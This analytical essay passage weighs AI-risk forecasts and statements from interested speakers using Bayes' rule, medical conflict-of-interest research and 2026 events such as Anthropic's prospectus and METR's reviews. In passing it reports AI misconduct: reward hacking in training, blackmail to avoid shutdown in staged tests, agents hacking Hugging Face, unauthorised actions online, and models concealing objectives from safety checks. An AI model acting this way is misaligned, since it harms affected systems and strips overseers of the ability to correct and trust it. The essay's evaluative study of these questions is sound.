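Altman made his prediction to Bloomberg, and the term he referred to ends in January 2029. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) cited the prediction as part of its evidence that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all expected AGI within five years. Whether the prediction counts as correct may depend on what people agree to call AGI. In a survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour.

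*AI 2027* is a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The AI Futures Project team that wrote it considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median dates were later. Two of the team, Lifland and Kokotajlo, estimate in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised that estimate to 75%. The team had expected scores on SWE-bench Verified, a software-repair test, to rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. The best model reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annual revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion they had forecast.

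Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own work, which leaves room for generous choices. They found that coding time horizons were growing at 104% of the pace in a typical run of their model, but at only 66% of the pace on their published graph, which contained an error. To their credit, they reported both figures, which lead to quite different verdicts.

The group's expected dates have since moved earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for AI that a lab would value above all its human software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the three shortened their timelines slightly, but acknowledged that nobody knows what time horizon would amount to full automation of coding, or whether any would (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026).

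*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November all its contributors thought AI able to replace a lab's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Their main reason was METR's finding that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had given that speedup less than a 4% chance.

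The scenario predicted faster progress on SWE-bench than occurred in 2025, but on this measure it was about five months too slow in 2026. The estimate is uncertain, since METR would not be surprised by any overall speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times. Still, because the forecasters are willing to report a large miss, their revisions are more credible than those of someone who never records a probability.

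### What a track record can show

With so few forecasts, luck matters a great deal. If one speaker is right 80% of the time and another 50%, and each makes three independent forecasts, the weaker forecaster will do at least as well about 35% of the time. Real forecasts are not independent. LeCun's claims about objects, planning and driving all rest on his view that text leaves out too much about the world, so they amount to fewer than three tests of his judgement.

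A poor record of forecasting AI capabilities mainly lowers trust in someone's claims about how soon the danger might come. In the earlier worked examples, the estimated risk rises in proportion to the chance of human-level AI by 2035. The chances of misalignment and failed containment stay the same, because a theorem or a piece of software is not evidence about either.

Correcting for LeCun's underestimates of LLMs need not change his dates much, since he already expects human-level AI fairly soon, but it does change which design might get there first. The guardrails that reassure him are part of his own planner, and he has called LLMs intrinsically unsafe. Someone who accepts all his views on safety but thinks LLMs will get there first therefore has reason to worry.

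### The few forecasts about control

Forecasts about whether people can control AI are rarer, and most lack a date or a clear test. These five are among the easiest to check.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei and co-authors, 2016 | Learning systems may earn their reward without doing what their designers intended | Right |
| LeCun and Zador, 2019 | AI did not evolve, so it lacks the survival instinct that leads to a desire to dominate | Partly right |
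| OpenAI, July 2023 | A new team aims to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence "in four years" | Open until July 2027 |
| Amodei, September 2026 | A swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months | Open until September 2027 |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | Larger incidents could come within a year or two if security does not keep up | Open until October 2028 |

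The 2016 warning has held up well. Claude cheated in Anthropic's training environments, and OpenAI concluded that its agents had used misaligned strategies in the Hugging Face incident. LeCun and Zador's forecast has had mixed results. No AI has shown a general wish to dominate people, but in staged tests, models from several developers resorted to blackmail to avoid shutdown, even though nobody had deliberately given them a survival instinct. OpenAI stated a goal rather than a prediction, and it disbanded the team working on that goal in May 2024, less than a year after announcing the team.

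Marcus also made a checkable forecast about harm, though not about loss of control. In December 2022 he wrote in Wired that 2023 might well bring "our first death by chatbot". The following March the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported that a man had killed himself after weeks of conversation with a chatbot. His widow held the chatbot partly responsible. Marcus had underestimated deep learning in March 2022, but he was right that December about a danger from systems he considered weak.

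These results concern errors that people survived and could study, so they barely test anyone's estimate of extinction risk. If the risk is 10% over ten years, spread evenly, the chance of surviving the first year is about 99%, so surviving that year is almost as likely on Hinton's estimate as on LeCun's. Amodei's and Hassabis's warnings concern nearer dates, but both said "could" without giving a probability, so an uneventful 2027 would not prove either wrong.

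## How much weight to give an interested speaker

Few forecasts about controlling AI can be checked yet, so anyone forming an opinion on extinction risk today has to rely partly on people with a stake in the answer. Medicine has had a similar problem for decades, and medical researchers have measured how experts' stakes relate to their conclusions.

### What medical researchers have measured

In the mid-1990s doctors disagreed about the safety of calcium-channel antagonists, a common class of heart and blood-pressure drugs. Stelfox and colleagues (1998), in *Conflict-of-Interest in the Debate over Calcium-Channel Antagonists*, classified English-language articles from March 1995 to September 1996 about the dispute as supportive, neutral or critical, and asked the authors about their finances. Of the supportive authors, 96% had financial ties to a company that made the drugs, compared with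 60% of the neutral authors and 37% of the critics.

The gap is large, but it doesn't show that money changed anyone's mind. Companies may have hired doctors who already liked the drugs. And 43% of the critics had ties to some drug company, so industry money evidently didn't guarantee approval.

The finding only partly applies to AI. Stelfox and colleagues could compare authors who had ties and authors who had none, but nearly every prominent speaker on AI risk has a company, a research programme or a reputation at stake. The stakes are also larger, because LeCun, Amodei and Bengio have each built an organisation around a technical approach, and changing that is harder than it is for a doctor who takes a consulting fee to prescribe a different drug.

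Sponsorship is also related to experimental results. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* describes a 2017 review by Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence. The review covered 75 studies that compared more than 8,000 trials in total. Industry-sponsored trials had favourable results about 27% more often than other trials, and favourable conclusions about 34% more often. Yet they did no worse on most standard checks of method, such as how patients were assigned to treatments. The bias probably enters when a company chooses what to compare its drug with and which results to publish.

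*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports a similar pattern among 409 trials with at least some industry funding. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials funded by industry alone and in 80% of those with mixed funding. A reader can therefore expect favourable results from a company's own trial before reading the paper.

An AI lab that evaluates its own models can likewise choose the tests and decide which results to release. But nobody can run a trial that measures extinction, so there are no independent results to compare with the labs' own, and no reason to think that 27% is the right correction. The Cochrane review is more useful for showing where to look for bias. A lab can run competent tests and report accurate numbers, yet still give a misleading overall picture because of what it left out.

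The usual remedy is to tell the audience about the conflict of interest. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested this remedy with jars of coins. Volunteers saw a jar briefly from a distance and guessed its value after hearing from an adviser who had seen it close up. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, and others if it was high.

Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those paid for high guesses suggested about $20 when the volunteers didn't know about the incentive and about $24 when they did. Volunteers who knew took about $6 off the advice, compared with about $3 for those who didn't, so the larger discount didn't fully offset the $4 increase in the advice.

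Cain and colleagues suggest that disclosure made the advisers feel entitled to exaggerate, and gave them a reason to, since they expected people to discount their advice. In a follow-up, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), they tested both mechanisms and also found that people discount biased advice better when they see it alongside unbiased advice.

Later experiments disagree about whether disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that the experiments in which it helped made it unrealistically obvious that the adviser was lying on purpose. A founder who sincerely believes in a design gives the audience no such clue. Most people who follow AI already know that LeCun runs a rival to the LLM companies and that Amodei sells LLMs, but the coin experiment suggests that people who know about a speaker's stake still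 don't know how much to discount the speaker's claims.

### Calculating the discount

Probability theory gives a way to work it out. Take the claim that the risk from AI is high, by whatever definition the listener prefers. Bayes' rule is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds the listener gave the claim before hearing the speaker. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the speaker is to make the statement if the claim is true than if it is false.

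Suppose a listener starts with a 10% probability that the risk is high, which is odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. A founder who needs calm investors says the risk is negligible. The listener thinks this founder would say so 95% of the time if the risk were low and 80% if it were high. The likelihood ratio is 0.80/0.95 = 0.84, the posterior odds are 0.111 × 0.84 = 0.094, and the probability falls only to 8.6%.

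An independent expert might say the same thing 90% of the time if the risk were low, but only 20% of the time if it were high. Hearing it from that expert would move the listener's estimate much further, to 2.4%. The table also includes some alarming statements. All the figures are illustrative.

| Speaker | Statement | Chance of saying it if risk is high | Chance of saying it if risk is low | Listener moves from 10% to |
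|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder who gains from calm | "Negligible" | 80% | 95% | 8.6% |
| Independent expert | "Negligible" | 20% | 90% | 2.4% |
| Lab that gains from alarm | "Grave" | 90% | 70% | 12.5% |
| Independent expert | "Grave" | 80% | 10% | 47% |
| Founder who gains from calm | "Grave" | 20% | 5% | 31% |

Discounting a speaker's claim because they have a stake in the answer should move the listener back towards 10%, but not past it. If the founder would say "negligible" whatever the truth, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the listener stays at 10%. The listener could take the founder's calm as a sign of high risk only by believing that the founder is more likely to be calm when the danger is greater, which would need a special explanation. Likewise, a listener who decides that the alarmed lab is only advertising should return to 10% rather than drop to 5%.

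How much weight a speaker deserves depends on whether they would say something different if the facts were different. Honesty doesn't guarantee this, because a sincere person with a fixed conviction may be no more responsive to the facts than a paid one. LeCun has given much the same reasons for calm since 2019, before LLMs impressed the public and before he had a company to promote. He therefore didn't invent the argument for AMI Labs, but for the same reason, his repeating it in 2026 tells a listener little about the models of 2026. Hinton's alarm in 2023 was more informative because his view had changed with the technical evidence.

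The method's weakness is that the listener has to guess the probabilities. A critic of LeCun will guess 95% and 80%, while an admirer will guess 90% and 20%. Writing the guesses down at least shows where they disagree, and old statements provide some evidence for choosing between them. If a company described the danger in the same terms before and after a large change in its models, a listener has reason to move the two percentages closer together.

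### Counting people who agree

Labs and campaigners often point to how many experts share their view, but people who share a research bet may also share its mistakes. If *n* people make estimates with errors of the same typical size, and the errors of any two people have correlation *r*, then their average is as accurate as the average of a smaller number of independent people:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

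If ten people's errors have a correlation of 0.6, the effective number of independent people is 10/(1 + 9 × 0.6) = 10/6.4, or about 1.6. Adding more people hardly helps, since a hundred count as about 1.66 and the limit is 1/0.6, or about 1.67. Two people with independent errors are therefore worth more than any number of people trained in the same laboratory whose errors are this correlated.

Suppose ten experts each make a calming statement with a likelihood ratio of 0.5. If their errors were independent, the combined ratio would be 0.5 to the tenth power, about 0.001, and a listener's prior of 10% would fall to roughly 0.01%. If their errors are correlated so that the ten count as only 1.6 independent experts, the combined ratio is about 0.34 and the estimate falls only to 3.6%.

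The philosopher Alvin Goldman made a related point in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). He imagines a guru whose disciples believe whatever he tells them. Since they would agree with him whether he was right or wrong, someone who has already heard the guru learns nothing more from them. Goldman adds that a colleague who usually agrees but would sometimes have caught a mistake still provides some evidence, even without being fully independent.

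Nobody has measured the correlation for AI researchers, and 0.6 is only an example. The correlation must also vary with the question. Researchers who build LLMs probably make similar mistakes about how fast LLMs will improve, since they all extend the same trends, but they can differ about control, as Amodei and Zuckerberg do. Agreement between people with different bets therefore deserves more attention than many signatures from one camp. When LeCun and an OpenAI safety researcher both said that labs' test environments leak, their agreement was stronger evidence than the same complaint from two people at AMI Labs would have been.

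### What free talk can convey

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a listener can learn from an interested speaker whose messages carry no direct penalty and can't be verified. Economists call such messages cheap talk.

Their model is easy to adapt to an AI lab. Suppose the danger from a new AI system could be anything from 0 to 100, with every level equally likely. The lab knows the level, but the government doesn't and will set precautions to match the level it expects. The lab wants precautions 10 points lighter than the danger warrants. If the government believed exact figures, the lab would report 10 points too low, so the government can't take exact figures at face value.

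A vaguer message can still be honest. Suppose the lab says "low" when the danger is below 70 and "high" when it is above. The government prepares for 35, the average of the lower range, when it hears "low", and for 85 when it hears "high". A lab whose model is at 70 wants precautions of 60, which is 25 points from either, so it gains nothing by choosing one word over the other. It prefers to say "low" below 70 and "high" above 70, so the government can believe either word.

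If the lab wanted precautions 25 points lighter, the boundary would move up to 100. The lab would then say "low" at every level of danger, so the government would learn nothing.

The model assumes the government knows how biased the lab is, which is rarely true. But it helps explain why a precise number from an interested speaker deserves little more trust than a word like "serious". Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. A listener can reasonably conclude that Amodei considers the danger serious, without treating the range as a measurement.

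A statement is more informative when it goes against the speaker's interest, but how much more depends on how rarely the speaker would make it if it were false. In the last row of the earlier table, the founder who gains from calm calls the risk grave, and the listener's estimate rises from 10% to 31%. This is less than the 47% the listener reaches after hearing the independent expert, because the founder in the example would sometimes give a false alarm, perhaps to appear responsible. If the founder gave false alarms only 0.5% of the time, the likelihood ratio would be 40 and the listener's estimate would rise to 82%.

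Anthropic made a statement of this kind in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026. Reports published on 30 July and 4 August had described Claude models taking unauthorised actions on the live internet during security tests. Anthropic admitted to a failure of operational security and to two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. It could have instead blamed the test environment, which was set up incorrectly in three cases.

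The admission counts for somewhat less because the UK AI Security Institute had already reported one of the incidents. Anthropic also gave legislators a more convenient account. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a complaint about a letter to Congress in which the company blamed the faulty setup rather than misaligned goals. Anthropic later backed away from the letter, and Amodei has conceded that the company could have handled it better. But legislators had already heard the explanation that gave them less reason to regulate, as self-interest would predict.

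### What Anthropic told investors

A share prospectus is better evidence of a company's real opinion than a speech, because American law lets investors sue over a prospectus that misstates or omits something important. Anthropic filed its own, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October. The State of AI, a news site, argues that Anthropic had until then had unusually little to lose by discussing existential risk, since its willingness to name the danger was part of its brand, whereas it wrote the prospectus's risk factors under legal liability.

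The warnings are extreme. Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company share this concern. It warned that its models write much of its code and do a growing share of its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work or weaken the training of its successors. It also said its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives, so it may become less able to measure how well aligned they are. It added that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

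But companies face legal liability mainly for the risks they leave out, since investors whose shares collapse may sue over an omission, while nobody sues over a listed risk that never materialised. A careful lawyer would therefore include a warning about extinction whether the chance was 20% or 0.1%, which brings the likelihood ratio close to 1.

The length of a company's risk warnings is weak evidence of how dangerous its technology is. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) compares risk sections by word count. Anthropic's has 69,800 words, while Meta's, written for its own share sale, had 15,600. But Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, used 50,400 words, and few people consider quantum computers a threat to civilisation.

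Comparing Anthropic's prospectus with Amodei's essays is more revealing. In June he wrote that biological risks might soon follow the cyber risks of the newest models, and that "serious AI autonomy risks may not be far behind". His essays discuss at length how models acquire dangerous behaviour and what governments should do. By contrast, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most alignment problems as ordinary technical ones. He concludes that Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety to sound like a normal company.

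The two also differ in emphasis on AI that improves itself. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as presenting this as the core of the business plan and warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. Within weeks, Amodei proposed legal speed limits to prevent full self-improvement. These positions are compatible, since a company may pursue something it wants the law to restrict for everyone, and Amodei had asked for coordinated limits in September. Still, investors learned that Anthropic intends to compete for a capability that Amodei publicly describes as a danger.

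In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else, and suggests that AI needs a second kind of prospectus for the public. This is a fair proposal for reform, but the omission is weak evidence about Anthropic's beliefs, because securities law requires companies to disclose risks to people who buy the shares.

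The warnings don't seem to have cost Anthropic much money either. It raised more than $81 billion in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the largest share sale on record, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks. It might have raised even more without the warnings, but investors were still willing to pay that much for a company that warns of extinction.

### Delayed releases and lost sales

Conduct that costs money is harder to fake than speech. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz reproduces Amodei's own list of things Anthropic did for safety at commercial cost. It includes delaying the release of Mythos (a model with exceptional hacking ability), putting strict filters on biological questions, refusing to sell to companies based in China, and supporting SB 53, a California law on advanced AI.

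Anthropic also refused to let the US military use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Nolan reports that in February President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, and that the Department of War designated the company a national security risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Losing the government as a customer is costly, but it is stronger evidence of Anthropic's concern about how people use AI than of concern about losing control of AI.

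OpenAI has made some sacrifices too. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced on 7 August that it had paused parts of the development of its Astra model after internal tests showed significant progress in coding and cybersecurity. X-Risk Daily reported the following week that, eleven days after that announcement, OpenAI said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, and that it also delayed a release for a safety review. These steps came soon after its agents had hacked Hugging Face, so OpenAI also had its reputation to repair.

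Each of these sacrifices has another possible explanation, innocent or cynical. Withholding a model because it is too dangerous also advertises how capable it is. Amodei points out that a critic could find an ulterior motive for every item on his list. Mowshowitz doesn't believe there was a scheme, but he thinks other legitimate considerations forced the company to act as it did in several cases. Amodei, as chief executive, also chose which sacrifices to list, so he could pick the ones that help his case, as a drug company can when it chooses trials. Nathan Calvin, the critic he was answering, had offered a different list, which included $500 billion in deals for computing power and the abandoned commitment to pause unilaterally.

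Outsiders often can't tell how much a lab sacrificed. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety. Competitors and governments can't easily tell whether that meant a delay of a week or several months, or what the company would have done anyway.

A costly act is mainly evidence that a speaker is sincere, and a sincere speaker can be wrong. Suppose a listener thinks an alarmed lab is as likely to be sincere as not. If it is sincere, it is as reliable as the independent expert in the table. If it isn't, it calls the danger grave 90% of the time when the risk is high and 70% of the time when it is low. The lab's warning raises the listener's estimate that the risk is high from 10% to 19%. It also lowers the probability that the lab is sincere from 50% to 19%, because an insincere lab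 would give the warning far more often. Then the lab delays a profitable release, which a sincere lab would do half the time and an insincere one a tenth of the time. The probability that the lab is sincere rises to 54%, and the estimate that the risk is high rises to 31%. Further sacrifices can't raise that estimate above 47%, the figure for the independent expert.

LeCun's calm about AI risk is harder to test this way because AMI Labs had no product when it raised its first billion dollars, so it has had nothing to delay. His criticism of LLMs while he worked for Meta is the nearest equivalent, but it is stronger evidence of his sincerity about LLMs than of his confidence in guardrails.

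### Motives and arguments

The discussion so far concerns testimony, which listeners accept partly because of who gives it. But when listeners can check an argument themselves, rejecting it because of its source is the genetic fallacy, which is common in discussions of AI risk.

In June 2026 LeCun told CNBC that xAI was "kind of a failure", and one reason he gave was that its founding team had left or been fired. Constantin (2026) points out in *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble* that LeCun is selling an alternative. That is a good reason to be careful with his overall verdict on xAI and his warning that AI labs face a "big bubble explosion" unless they raise prices. But anyone can check whether the founders have left, regardless of LeCun's shares in AMI Labs.

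The dispute over calcium-channel antagonists shows why it is risky to judge a claim only by the speaker's motives. In 2002 ALLHAT, a large American trial, found that patients taking amlodipine, one of the longer-acting drugs in the class, had about as many heart attacks and coronary deaths as patients taking a cheap diuretic, but more heart failure. The trial didn't clear every drug in the class, but someone who had counted the supporters' financial ties in 1998 and concluded that all these drugs caused heart attacks would have been wrong about one of the most widely used.

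Motive still has some bearing on arguments, because a speaker chooses which ones to present. A listener who checked only the multiplication in LeCun's comparison of a child with an LLM would miss the objection about people blind from birth. Listeners can look for such objections from people with the opposite interest. Cain and colleagues similarly found that a biased estimate does less harm beside an unbiased one.

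Many arguments about AI are too technical for an outsider to check. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice in this position can use to choose between experts who disagree: the arguments the experts exchange, how many other experts agree with each one, how other experts judge their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records.

Credentials are little help in judging who is right about AI risk, since Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared a Turing Award and disagree about it. Counting supporters doesn't work when they have all made the same research bet. Nearly everyone has an interest, so having one does little to set a speaker apart. Track records mostly concern what AI can do rather than whether people can control it.

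Goldman suggests that a novice who can't follow the evidence may still notice whether an expert answers the other side's objections. Bengio and his colleagues have largely accepted the objection that their predictor might form hypotheses about itself. LeCun has answered some objections, but he doesn't seem to have addressed the risk that someone deletes the guardrails from an open model. This is some evidence in Bengio's favour, but it isn't strong, because a fluent debater can appear to answer an objection without doing so, and a busy scientist may ignore a good one.

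### METR's check on Anthropic

Outside evaluators can check claims that a novice can't. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic assessed its models up to 15 July and raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It argued that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that undetected severe and pervasive misalignment was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment.

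METR published its review of that argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

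If the July models were safe because Anthropic had trained them well, a more capable successor trained the same way might be safe too, but if they were safe because they couldn't do enough damage, each gain in ability makes the reassurance less reliable. A reader who knew only that METR and Anthropic both said "low" would miss this difference.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a second review published in November, drew on much greater access. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates research.

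These reviews have limits as an independent check. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, though it redacted nothing. Even an unused veto matters, because readers can't know whether Anthropic would have allowed a harsher review to appear. Unpublished medical trials create the same problem. METR faced much heavier redactions in its separate assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating.

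Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers the title question with a flat no. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

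The criticism is a strong argument against relying on METR in place of a regulator, but a weaker reason to ignore its findings. If the errors of METR and Anthropic have a correlation of 0.6, their agreement counts as 2/1.6 = 1.25 independent opinions, so METR's conclusion that the risk was low adds only modestly to Anthropic's own. METR's criticisms deserve more weight, because a reviewer with friends at the company has less reason to invent them. METR's agreement also means more because it sometimes disagrees in public. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* says the report's February edition didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

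### A procedure for weighing a statement

Someone who hears a lab leader or famous scientist talk about AI risk can go through five steps.

1. Restate the claim so that it could turn out wrong, with a particular kind of AI, a particular harm and a date.
2. Check whatever facts and arguments an outsider can check, and ignore the speaker's motives while doing so.
3. For the rest, estimate how likely the speaker would be to say this if it were true, and if it were false. Statements from before the speaker had a stake are the best guide.
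4. Count people who share the speaker's bet as fewer voices than they are.
5. Look for costs the speaker has paid, and for a verdict from someone who was free to disagree.

In Seoul in October 2026, LeCun said that current AI is not clever enough to control humanity. This reassurance covers only today's systems, and his opinion alone should move a listener very little, because he has long held a low opinion of LLMs and has a company that competes with them. If the listener starts with a 10% chance that current models could take control and uses the founder's figures from the table, the estimate falls to 8.6%.

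METR's evaluators have spent years looking for dangerous abilities in LLMs and don't sell world models, but in their October review they also thought limited capability was the main reason for safety. If they would reach that conclusion 90% of the time when current models can't take control and 30% of the time when current models can, the estimated probability that current models can take control falls to about 3%. LeCun's remark is probably right, and most of the reason to believe it comes from METR. The 3% doesn't apply to next year's models or to the objective-driven systems that AMI Labs wants to build.

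In September 2026, Amodei warned that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. A testable version of this alarming claim is that by September 2027 some group of agents will be able to do this unless developers prevent it. An outsider can confirm that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and that Claude models entered systems without permission, but both incidents fall far short of taking over the internet.

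The rest is Amodei's judgement. He was preparing to sell shares, and a slowdown that binds everyone may suit a company in the lead, but he has worried about AI since before Anthropic existed. If he would give this warning 90% of the time when it was true and 60% of the time when it wasn't, a listener who thought it 10% likely to be true should raise that to 14%. An equally confident warning from another LLM lab, whose errors had a 0.6 correlation with his, would raise it only to about 16%.

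A test would change the listener's estimate much more. An evaluator could put a large group of agents in a sealed copy of a well-defended network and see whether they spread through it. Suppose the agents would succeed 60% of the time if Amodei's warning is true and 5% of the time if it isn't. Success would raise the listener's estimate that the warning is true from 14% to 67%, and failure would lower it to about 7%.
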